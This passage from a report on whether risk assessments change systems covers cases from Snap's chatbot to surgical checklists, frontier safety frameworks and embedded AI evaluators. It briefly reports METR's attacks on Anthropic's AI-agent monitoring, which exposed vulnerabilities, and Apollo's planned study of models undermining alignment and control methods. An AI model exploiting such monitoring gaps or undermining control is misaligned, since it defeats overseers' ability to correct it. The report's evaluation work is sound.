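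Before trying the model on new applications, the officials analyzed it for bias on characteristics such as applicants' age, country of birth and nationality, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. When tests revealed bias, they revised the model. They then ran a pilot on real applications and committed in the register to decide afterward whether the new way of working was better for Amsterdam's citizens.

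According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary, some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system.

Concern about bias clearly mattered, because without it the city would have had no reason to measure bias. But both times, measurements rather than written answers exposed the problem. An official who filled in a questionnaire between the revision and the pilot could truthfully have written that the city had tested for bias and corrected it. New applicants can differ from past ones, so a correction that works on old cases may not work on new ones.

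Nobody outside the city had to force the decision. The pilot was limited and had a decision scheduled at its end, so stopping was fairly easy. The journalists also report that the system was neither fair nor effective. A biased model that works poorly is easier to give up than one that catches a lot of fraud, so the case doesn't show what the officials would have done if fairness had been the only problem.

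### Snap's chatbot and its five assessments

Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, launched a chatbot called My AI in 2023. It sends users' messages to a language model from OpenAI and returns the replies. UK law required Snap to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before the launch. Snap had to describe how it would process personal data, assess whether the processing was necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to users, and set out measures to address them.

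The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated, and its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) gives an unusually detailed history of the document and the product.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24, 2023 | Snap completes its first DPIA |
| February 27 | Snap launches My AI for paying subscribers |
| April 13 | Second DPIA |
| April 19 | Snap opens My AI to all UK users |
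| May 19 and 26 | Third and fourth DPIAs |
| October 6 | The ICO threatens to stop My AI's use of UK personal data |
| November 22 | Fifth DPIA |
| December 18–22 | Snap introduces a reworded notice for users |
| May 21, 2024 | The ICO accepts the fifth DPIA |

In the first four versions of its assessment, Snap rated the risks in a table without explaining the ratings. It rated harm to users aged 13 to 17 as probable and significant. It marked the risk that would remain after its safeguards as high, and accepted it. That rating meant Snap had to consult the regulator, the ICO, before launch, but it hadn't. Snap later said that its staff had judged the remaining risk to be medium, but that somebody had recorded it wrongly and nobody had noticed the error in any of the four versions. The ICO accepted this explanation, partly because a senior executive had signed a statement confirming it.

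Another of Snap's answers became outdated. It listed as a safeguard the notice people saw when they first used My AI, which told them not to share confidential or sensitive information. Between May and December 2023, that instruction was on a support page instead. Snap had given no reason for moving it, even though there was evidence that users were sharing sensitive data with the chatbot.

The threatened order would have lasted until the ICO confirmed in writing that a new DPIA met the law's requirements. Snap produced a new DPIA within seven weeks. In it, Snap now gave reasons for its ratings of seven risks, said which other safeguards it had considered and rejected, and went through all 15 principles of the ICO's code on designing services for children.

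Snap also made changes that users could see. It reworded the notice, and in February 2024 it told the ICO that parents could now switch My AI off on a teenager's account. Both are product changes, the fifth of the six steps from question to change, though neither is a major redesign.

The law's four requirements didn't change between February and November, so Snap's earlier versions serve as a rough comparison. Snap wrote four thin documents before the ICO threatened to stop the processing, and a detailed one afterward. The threat probably caused most of the improvement, but the ICO had also told Snap what was wrong with its answers. A reviewer who gave the same feedback but had no power to stop anything might have achieved some of it. Snap also maintained that its detailed risk assessments were in separate internal documents, so its engineers may have considered the risks more carefully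 than the early DPIAs suggest.

The ICO judged Snap's assessment, not the chatbot's safety. For example, Snap had concluded that people would, if anything, be more cautious with My AI than with other online services. The ICO accepted that Snap had considered this but took no position on whether the conclusion was right. It also didn't rule on whether Snap had a valid legal basis for using the data.

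My AI ran throughout the investigation. About 13% of its UK users in April 2023 were aged 13 to 17. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks*, the ICO (2024) urged companies to deal with data protection risks before releasing generative AI products.

### A completed assessment that failed in court

South Wales Police also had a DPIA for its facial-recognition cameras, which was better than Snap's early versions. The software compared the faces of passersby with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people and alerted an officer to possible matches. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020), police used it on about 50 occasions between 2017 and 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near the cameras twice, took the police to court.

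In the DPIA, the police had to assess the risks to people's rights. They explained how the cameras worked, acknowledged that many people would find them intrusive, and concluded that their planned use would respect the right to private life. A lower court found the DPIA adequate in 2019.

The Court of Appeal disagreed in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), finding that the rules left officers too free to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. One watchlist category covered "persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. The judges found that the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) had been written on the assumption that the scheme was lawful, so it neither assessed the risks from these gaps nor proposed measures against them. They reached this conclusion even though they recognized that the police had tried to deal with the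 privacy question, and they rejected some of the other criticisms of the document.

A reviewer who only checked that every section of the DPIA had an answer would have passed it. The lower court examined it much more closely and also found no failure. The answers rested on a weak assumption, and it took a legal argument about the whole scheme to find it.

The police also hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, even though public bodies in Britain have a duty to consider whether their policies could discriminate. The judges noted that there was no clear evidence of such a difference, but the police couldn't have known that without checking.

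The police force did not need outside approval of its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before using the cameras, so it had already made roughly half a million scans when the Court of Appeal (2020) declared its past and ongoing use of the technology unlawful. The ruling did not permanently ban facial recognition, and narrower rules on watchlists and locations could answer the court's main objection. The judges thought the likely benefits outweighed the small intrusion on Bridges himself.

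### Stanford's review before funding

At Stanford University, researchers can't receive certain grants until a panel has reviewed their project's risks to society. *ESR*, a paper by the review's organizers, covers the first year of this Ethics and Society Review. Applicants write a statement of at least a page about what could go wrong, the principles they will follow to prevent it, and how those principles affect the design of their research. The organizers added the design requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

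At least two professors from different fields read each proposal. They can pass it with comments, ask the researchers to respond, or, as a last resort, recommend against funding. The funding program makes the final decision. In the first year, the panel considered 41 proposals and asked for responses on 16, including all six large grants. It eventually supported all 41, according to *ESR* (2021).

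Some researchers made specific commitments. After panelists raised the possibility that AI tutors would replace teachers, the team developing the tutors agreed to design them on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room. Another team, which was working on sensors to detect stress among employees, eventually agreed to explain its privacy protections in every paper. This may influence other engineers, but it wouldn't stop an oppressive employer from misusing the sensors.

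The organizers surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 smaller grants and heard from 23 projects. In their answers, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. Among researchers whom the panel had asked to respond, the figure was 67%. The panel had asked for responses on 29% of the smaller grants. If the survey had a similar mix, the figure for everyone else would be about 54%:

(58% − 0.29 × 67%) ÷ 0.71 ≈ 54%

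Only about ten projects had to respond, so a 13-point difference could easily be chance. Much of the reported influence therefore came from projects that passed without further discussion. Their researchers had written a statement, knowing that colleagues would read it, and had read the panel's comments. One engineer described spending two hours on possible misuses because the team didn't want to be embarrassed by missing something obvious.

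"Influenced" can mean very little, and the interviews suggest a more limited effect. Of 16 researchers, four could name something specific they had changed. One team was considering making privacy the central question of its research on buildings. Another researcher had changed how the project worked with local experts. Six expected the review to influence their project but were at too early a stage to name a change, and five thought it hadn't changed the design. The last said it might have, but the team had already collected its data.

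The organizers acknowledge that they didn't measure what researchers thought or planned before the review, and that a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of it. No one compared the finished projects with similar ones that had skipped the review.

The panel added something that the written prompt alone hadn't. Its members raised new issues on 26 of the 35 smaller projects.

By November 2024, the review had grown to cover more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI. Its scholars argue that making the review a condition of funding brings in researchers who would never volunteer for an ethics exercise. Unlike a card in a deck, a panel can also follow up on a vague answer. In the scholars' example, if researchers promise that a medical tool will augment doctors and not replace them, panelists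 might ask which features of the tool make that true.

### Safety frameworks as gates at AI companies

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models have written their own policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, for deciding whether a model can go ahead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, describes these frameworks as commitments to evaluate and mitigate severe risks (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated December 2025).

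A typical framework names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets the level at which it would be a serious concern. Staff then test each new model. If the model reaches that level, the company is supposed to have certain safeguards in place before releasing it.

The online shop could write a rule in the same form for its refund agent. Before the agent may pay refunds above $200, testers spend a week trying to talk it into paying one that the shop doesn't owe. If anyone succeeds, a clerk has to approve every refund above that amount. The managers would have agreed on the response before they knew the result and before they were under pressure to launch. In an ordinary card session, the team finds the threat first and then has to argue about what to do.

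Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied its framework in this way when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. Under the policy at the time, its staff had to determine whether a model could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but they could no longer rule it out as they had for earlier models. Anthropic therefore activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which included programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous help with these weapons, and tighter security to make the model harder to steal.

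Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, on the same day under the lower safety level. This difference in safeguards under the same policy is fairly good evidence that the evaluation result affected what the company did. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic had been preparing the stronger safeguards for some time and might have applied them to its most capable model anyway.

The company also wrote the rules, ran the tests and made the decision. Shortly before the release, it narrowed its security standard to exclude some threats from its own staff. It may have had good reasons, but a company that can change a standard shortly before having to meet it is much less constrained than Snap was by the order the ICO threatened to issue.

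Outsiders may not know whether a model has passed its pre-release assessment. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on March 25, 2025, and published its first model card, a short document about the model and its testing, about three weeks later. Critics objected to the delay and said the card lacked detail. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking an international pledge on transparency about AI safety. Google maintained that it had tested the model before release. That may well be true, and the late card doesn't prove otherwise, but the public had no way to check the company's judgment during those weeks.

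### Outside assessors inside the companies

When a company judges its own models, an outsider can still examine the judgment. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR did not have to leave out anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

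METR also reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic discussed the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research and development. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions and shared five passages removed from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Afterward, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in the updated review. A more accurate risk report can lead to better decisions later, but revising it doesn't itself make a model safer.

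A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for security and for monitoring AI agents. METR reports that the attacks exposed several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could have answered many questions about its monitoring honestly without mentioning these vulnerabilities, because it didn't know about them.

Assessors who see only the finished model may come too late. Apollo Research, a safety organization, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a company may use a model internally long before release, and that many risks depend on the procedures around it. A test of the final model can't show whether the company's monitors cover every place where its staff use the model.

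In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the arrangement to having bank examiners on the premises. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

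Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. METR wrote that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the risks METR assesses. But readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, and METR noted that a lot of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

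METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This is a useful protection because readers can discount the conclusions if they know that important evidence is missing, which they may not know when reading an ordinary published assessment.

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

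According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. They may also explain publicly what limits they worked under. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception.

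In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and their planned investigations, but concluded that the terms didn't fulfill Altman's pledge.

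It is too early to know whether these assessors will change any models. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they will end in March 2027. The terms mainly concern access and publication, so the assessors will have to rely on persuading the company or informing the public. Redactions weaken their influence on the public but not necessarily on the company, whose managers can read the full findings.

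### Questions, tests and the power to refuse

In almost all of these cases, something besides the questions could have produced the result.

| Case | Who could refuse | What changed | What besides the questions could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | City officials | They revised the model, then dropped it | Bias measurements and poor performance |
| Snap | The ICO, after launch | Fuller DPIA, reworded notice, parental switch | The threatened order and the ICO's detailed criticism |
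| South Wales Police | Judges, after about 50 uses | A court declared the use unlawful | Bridges's lawsuit |
| Stanford | The funding program, advised by the panel | Four of 16 interviewees named changes | The panel's comments and researchers' existing interest |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards | Capability tests and safeguards already in preparation |

The questions still had a role, because Amsterdam's officials had to think of bias before they could measure it, and Anthropic's staff needed a defined capability to test for. But in both cases somebody also had to collect evidence that could disprove the answer they hoped for. Snap's staff could fill in a rating without such evidence, and the ratings had little visible effect for nine months.

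Reviewers who can refuse approval may also miss a risk if they look only at the document. The ICO's threat led Snap to produce a much better data protection impact assessment (DPIA), but a careful analysis could have satisfied the ICO even if it reached the wrong conclusion about how teenagers behave. Testing can find a serious problem and measure it accurately, but the company can still launch if approval doesn't depend on the results.

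These cases can't show how often assessments change systems, because nobody chose them at random. Suppose that 1,000 organizations assess their systems and 50 of them make a major change as a result. If the public hears about half of those 50 but only 2% of the other 950, there will be 25 published cases of change and 19 of no change. Someone who took the published cases as typical would conclude that 57% of assessments lead to a major change, when the true figure is 5%.

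The selection of cases that become public can also make assessments look worse than they are. Journalists won't report on a developer who reads a card, notices a missing stop button and quickly adds one. Regulators and courts mostly deal with projects that have gone wrong, and a company that abandons a bad idea after an early assessment has little reason to announce it. Amsterdam's case is well documented partly because the city released several versions of its model and data on real applicants after a public records request.

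It is also unknown what would have happened to each project without an assessment. Amsterdam's officials might have dropped their model because it performed poorly, regardless of what the bias analysis found. Snap might have given parents a switch anyway, since parents tend to want one.

Dated records can narrow these possibilities. The ICO could compare five versions of Snap's DPIA and two versions of the notice, so it is clear that the improvements came after October 6. A team that uses a card deck could keep similar evidence by saving its diagram and list of planned work just before the session.

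## What trials of surgical checklists show about when a checklist works

Researchers have tested a surgical checklist by comparing how many patients died or had complications with and without it. Nobody has made a similar comparison for an AI card deck. The estimated benefit of the checklist varies across the surgical studies, and some of the likely reasons also apply to AI teams.

### Three pauses in an operation

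The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The operating team goes through its 19 items aloud at three points. The table follows the description in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009).

| Pause | When | Who speaks | Examples of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Before anesthesia | At least the nurse and an anesthesia professional | The patient has confirmed their identity and the procedure; the team knows about any allergy |
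| Time out | Before the first cut | The whole team, including the surgeon, anesthesia staff and nurses | Everyone has given their name and role; the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour |
| Sign out | Before the patient leaves the room | The nurse reads out the items, then the surgeon, nurse and anesthesia professional discuss recovery | The count of needles and sponges is complete; any specimen has the right label |

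The checklist's three pauses are short. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) watched videos of 45 operations in Copenhagen. The median sign-in took 1.8 minutes, and the other two pauses took less than a minute each.

### Eight hospitals before and after

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist at eight hospitals, in places as different as Seattle and rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterward, in the same operating rooms. The complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the rate of death in the hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

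The hospitals also got a lot of help. Each had a local project leader and the support of its administration. The researchers told the leaders about weaknesses they had found in their hospital's practice, and staff received training. The results therefore apply to the whole program, and a hospital that only hands out the checklist may do worse.

Haynes and colleagues also recorded whether staff took six basic safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. The share of patients who got all six rose from 34% to 57%. At one hospital in a low- or middle-income country, the share who got antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The fall in infections is easy to explain because doctors already knew that well-timed antibiotics prevent them.

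At another hospital, in a high-income country, staff took all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. None of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before, so the new conversations may have helped. Staff may also have been more careful because they were trying a new program, or the hospital may have been improving anyway. The study had no comparison hospitals to help separate these explanations.

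### Ontario's mandate

Ontario provided a much larger test when it required hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with about 106,000 in the three months after.

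The risk of death, adjusted for differences between patients, fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, and the fall in deaths could easily be chance. If it was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in those three months, which would be well worth a few minutes per operation.

### A randomized trial in Norway

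In a stepped-wedge trial, every group starts without the treatment, and researchers randomly choose the order in which the groups switch to it. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), used this design with five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals. The specialties adopted the checklist three to four weeks apart. Staggering the switch helps separate the checklist's effect from a general improvement over time, because specialties that have switched can be compared with those that haven't yet.

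Complications followed 19.9% of the 2,212 operations before the switch to the checklist and 11.5% of the 2,263 operations in which staff completed all three parts of it. Including the 820 operations in which staff skipped some or all of the checklist raises the second rate to 12.4%, still a large improvement.

The figures imply that about 15% of the 820 operations had complications, so patients did better than before even when staff hadn't completed the checklist. Staff had used part of it in most of these operations, which may have helped. Orthopedic surgery also rose from 33% of operations before the switch to 55% afterward, and orthopedic patients had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients.

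The improvement remained after Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, patients' health, time and other factors. However, the adjusted analysis left out the 820 operations where staff hadn't complied with the checklist. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, criticizes this exclusion because nobody investigated why staff hadn't complied. If they tended to skip the checklist when a patient was in serious trouble, leaving out those operations would make the checklist look more effective than it was.

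Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the fall was at the smaller hospital.

### Later reviews and trials

According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, the review of 25 studies found that complications decreased with the checklist in places with few resources, but the checklist didn't appear to be effective in developed countries. In several studies deaths fell but complications didn't, which is odd because a checklist should save lives mostly by preventing complications. For example, an Indian trial in the review randomly assigned 700 patients to surgery with or without the checklist. Fewer patients died in the checklist group, but the total complication rate didn't differ between the groups. The staff knew which group each patient was in, and what they learned from the checklist may have affected how they treated patients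 in the other group.

*Effect of a patient-driven perioperative intervention on health literacy* (Austarheim, Harris and colleagues, June 2026) tested a different kind of list, which patients use themselves to prepare for surgery and recover from it. It compared 208 patients who received the list with 137 who received only the standard information. The list didn't significantly improve patients' scores on a questionnaire about understanding and managing their health. The study was part of a larger trial and doesn't show whether the list prevented complications.

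### Ticked items and spoken items

One explanation for the disagreement is that many teams say they complete the WHO checklist but don't. In the Copenhagen operations, the electronic records marked 89% of the items as complete, but Møller and colleagues saw staff complete 47% on video. They counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so a nurse's silent check of a label would not have counted. But much of the checklist's purpose is to get staff to speak, because the rest of the team can't correct a mistake that nobody says aloud.

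*Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same gap in 212 blood-vessel procedures at a Belgian center. Staff reported completing 95.5% of the time-out items, but video showed that they completed 46.8%. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time out or complete it thoroughly. Turley and Brindle (2026) point out in *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on this study, that the person who reports compliance in a routine audit is often a team member and may feel pressure to report a good result.

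If Ontario's teams also skipped half the items, this would explain some of the disappointing result but probably not all of it. Complications fell by 36% in the eight-hospital study. If teams that did 47% of the items got 47% of that benefit, complications would fall by about 17%, but the Ontario data are hard to reconcile with a fall of much more than 10%. The benefit may not be proportional, however, and a team that rushes through half the items while people unwrap instruments may get none.

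### Training, time trends and the number of patients

The surgeon Lucian Leape offered another explanation for Ontario's result in an editorial summarized by AHRQ PSNet. He suggested that a checklist works when a hospital adapts it to local conditions, trains people in a consistent routine and involves the whole team. He preferred funding local efforts to a mandate. The evidence fits his explanation fairly well, because hospitals in both the eight-country study and the Norwegian trial adapted the checklist and trained their staff. But Ontario differed from them in other ways too, so the comparison can't show that training made the difference.

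Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve. Their death rate before they adopted the checklist was 0.71%, already slightly lower than the 0.8% that the eight-hospital study reported after adoption. A hospital that already gives nearly all patients antibiotics on time can't gain much from a reminder to do so.

If surgery is getting safer for other reasons, a checklist can look more effective than it is. The Scottish Government's *Fall in post-surgical deaths* reports a 36.6% fall in deaths after surgery since Scotland's hospitals introduced the checklist in 2008. The checklist was part of a wider patient safety program, so other measures probably account for some of the fall. Haynes and colleagues collected all the data for their eight-hospital study within a year to limit the effect of such trends. A trend toward safer surgery can't explain Ontario's result, because it would have made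 the checklist look more effective there.

Some studies were also too small to settle whether the checklist prevents deaths. Detecting a fall from 1.6% to 1.0%, with the same significance level and power as in the earlier calculation for a card-deck trial, takes about 5,600 patients in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.016 × 0.984 + 0.010 × 0.990) ÷ 0.006² ≈ 5,600

The Norwegian trial had 1,778 patients before the switch and 2,033 after. It could easily have missed a real reduction in deaths, so its result for deaths doesn't contradict the earlier study.

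Small numbers are a much weaker explanation for the Ontario result. The Ontario data are compatible with a reduction in deaths of up to about 20%, but not with the near-halving in the eight-hospital study. The most likely explanation for these results is that the checklist prevents complications when a trained team actually uses it and would otherwise often miss basic steps. A mandate can spread the checklist quickly, but it doesn't ensure that people stop and listen to each other.

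### Confirming known steps and searching for unknown problems

A card deck requires a different kind of work from a surgical checklist, where most items are steps the team already knows it should take. If the patient hasn't had antibiotics, everybody understands the problem and somebody can usually fix it right away. All six steps from question to change can happen within a few minutes, without a backlog or a product owner.

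The question on a threat card may be about how somebody could misuse a system that nobody has built yet. The team has to imagine the problem, judge whether it is real and invent a response, and approval may take weeks. As in the code review experiment, a reminder isn't enough if nobody on the team has the necessary knowledge.

The online shop could use both kinds of question for its refund agent. Before each release, a developer could request a $250 test refund and confirm that the payment tool holds it for approval, a routine check like a surgical team's sponge count. This test could pass every time without revealing that a customer can split a large refund into several small ones. Someone has to think of that trick first, and a good card might help. The team can then add a test for repeated refunds to the release checklist.

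Work done with a surgical checklist is also easier to check than work done with a card deck. An observer can watch a video of an operation and count how many checklist items the team said aloud. Someone watching a card session can count the cards the team read, but not the threats that everyone missed. Researchers can also compare complication rates, because surgeons use the same checklist for thousands of patients. An AI team may design its refund tool only once, and serious failures may be too rare to compare.

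The contrast with card decks isn't absolute, because the surgical checklist includes a few open-ended items. During the time out, the surgeon describes any critical or unexpected steps, and the anesthesia staff raise concerns about that patient. If these discussions explain the improvement at the hospital that already took the six basic steps, the surgical evidence also gives some support to card decks. None of these trials tested the discussions separately from the other items.

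The surgical studies are more useful as a warning about how lists fail. Operating teams skipped about half the items on a list that takes a few minutes, even with a patient in front of them. A deck that takes several hours gives people more reason to skip cards. But a team that uses a deck twice a year might still find the questions interesting, whereas surgical staff may go through the same list several times a day.

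## Which features would help an AI safety checklist catch failures of oversight

To catch failures of human oversight, an AI safety checklist needs questions based on how those failures happen in practice. For example, if reviewers stop reading what they approve, the company may not find out for months, because most of what they approve is fine. This is harder to detect than a surgical team forgetting the antibiotics, which the team can discover by asking.

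### Why human review fails

Many governments let officials use an algorithm on the condition that a person supervises it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared such policies with research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably provide the protection the policies call for. Green also argued that the policies create a false sense of security, which leaves vendors and policymakers less accountable for harm. A checklist answer of "a human reviews it" could therefore do damage if it persuades a manager to approve a system she would otherwise have questioned.

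Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favorably. A refund screen that approves with one click but requires a written reason for a rejection would create the same temptation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several remedies, including requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing.

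*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which the workers had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of the bias or none. A supervisor who knows the refund business may therefore do better than Green's conclusion suggests.

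But skilled people also miss mistakes that look plausible. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with basic Python skills or better to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a "silent defect" that broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks, and after most of the failures they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that she has checked properly. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, although better programmers caught more defects.

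An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so its exact size means little.

Workload makes careful review harder. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 1,000 requests a day, the first system would need 96 more reviews a day than the second.

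People who get too many approval requests may stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the agent's actions went through without a prompt. Some of these users had chosen to skip prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

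Reviewers also need a way to change what the system does. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback mattered. The course had used it to update the assistant only once. A new filter let them choose which conversations to read and made the job more interesting, but no change to the screen removed their doubt about whether their feedback had any effect. This is one small group, but the shop's supervisor is in a similar position when she reads yesterday's refunds and has no way to stop today's.

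*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs testing, including when the review happens, how well it works and how it can fail. A checklist can apply the same standard if its questions require test results.

### STPA: tracing who can act and what they know

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is a method for finding these weaknesses. Engineers have used it in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight. It is meant for accidents in which every part works correctly but the parts interact in a dangerous way. For example, the refund agent could pay a customer within its limits, the log could record the payment accurately, and the supervisor could read the log on time, but the shop would still lose the money.

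The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw the controllers, which are the people, programs or organizations that can act on something else. Add the actions each can take and the feedback each receives.
3. For each action, ask what happens if it is missing, wrong, mistimed, or stopped too soon or continued too long.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action, and write a requirement to prevent it.

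A data flow diagram shows where information goes, while this diagram also shows who can make something happen. On the shop's original diagram, the supervisor looks like part of the process because the log reaches her. In STPA's terms, she receives feedback but has no control action, so she can't control the payments.

Suppose the shop then adds the $200 hold and the stop switch. The questions in step 3 still turn up problems.

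| Problem with the action | Stopping all refunds | Approving a refund above $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The supervisor is off on Saturday and nobody else can use the switch | Several refunds of $180 never reach her for approval |
| Wrong | She stops refunds on a busy but normal day, and honest customers wait | She approves a false claim because the screen doesn't show the customer's history |
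| Mistimed | She presses the switch after the money has gone | The payment goes out while her approval is still pending |
| Wrong duration | A software restart turns refunds back on before anyone has fixed the fault | A manager lifts the hold for the holiday rush and forgets to restore it |

Each problem can have several causes. Refunds might continue on Saturday because the alert went to an office computer, the person on duty didn't know she was allowed to stop them, or she thought the agent never made mistakes. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, notes that engineers can write the resulting requirements in a testable form. For example, "no payment leaves more than ten seconds after someone presses the switch" is much easier to test than "improve weekend oversight."

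### What AI practitioners made of it

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) introduced STPA to 30 practitioners at six companies. Participants thought it would give their risk assessments a much-needed structure. They also liked that it starts from the people who could lose something and sets out four ways an action can be unsafe. They were less sure that their companies would use it. One product manager described such methods as "so far from where our engineering culture is at", and said engineers would need very different incentives. Participants wanted concrete evidence of its results before they tried it.

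These were first impressions from interviews, most of which lasted an hour. Only two of the 30 interviewees were engineers, so the study also provides little evidence about whether developers would tolerate the method.

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) then applied STPA themselves to how training data for an image generator was prepared, how the generator was combined with other models, and how artists used it. They found social and ethical hazards, although STPA wasn't designed for that purpose. Each analysis took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours, not counting the workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight experts that supplied the information.

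By comparison, a three-hour card session with five people takes 15 person-hours. STPA therefore doesn't have to take more time than a deck, at least for one part of a system. But an analyst working alone may miss problems that a developer knows about, such as a stop button that was never connected.

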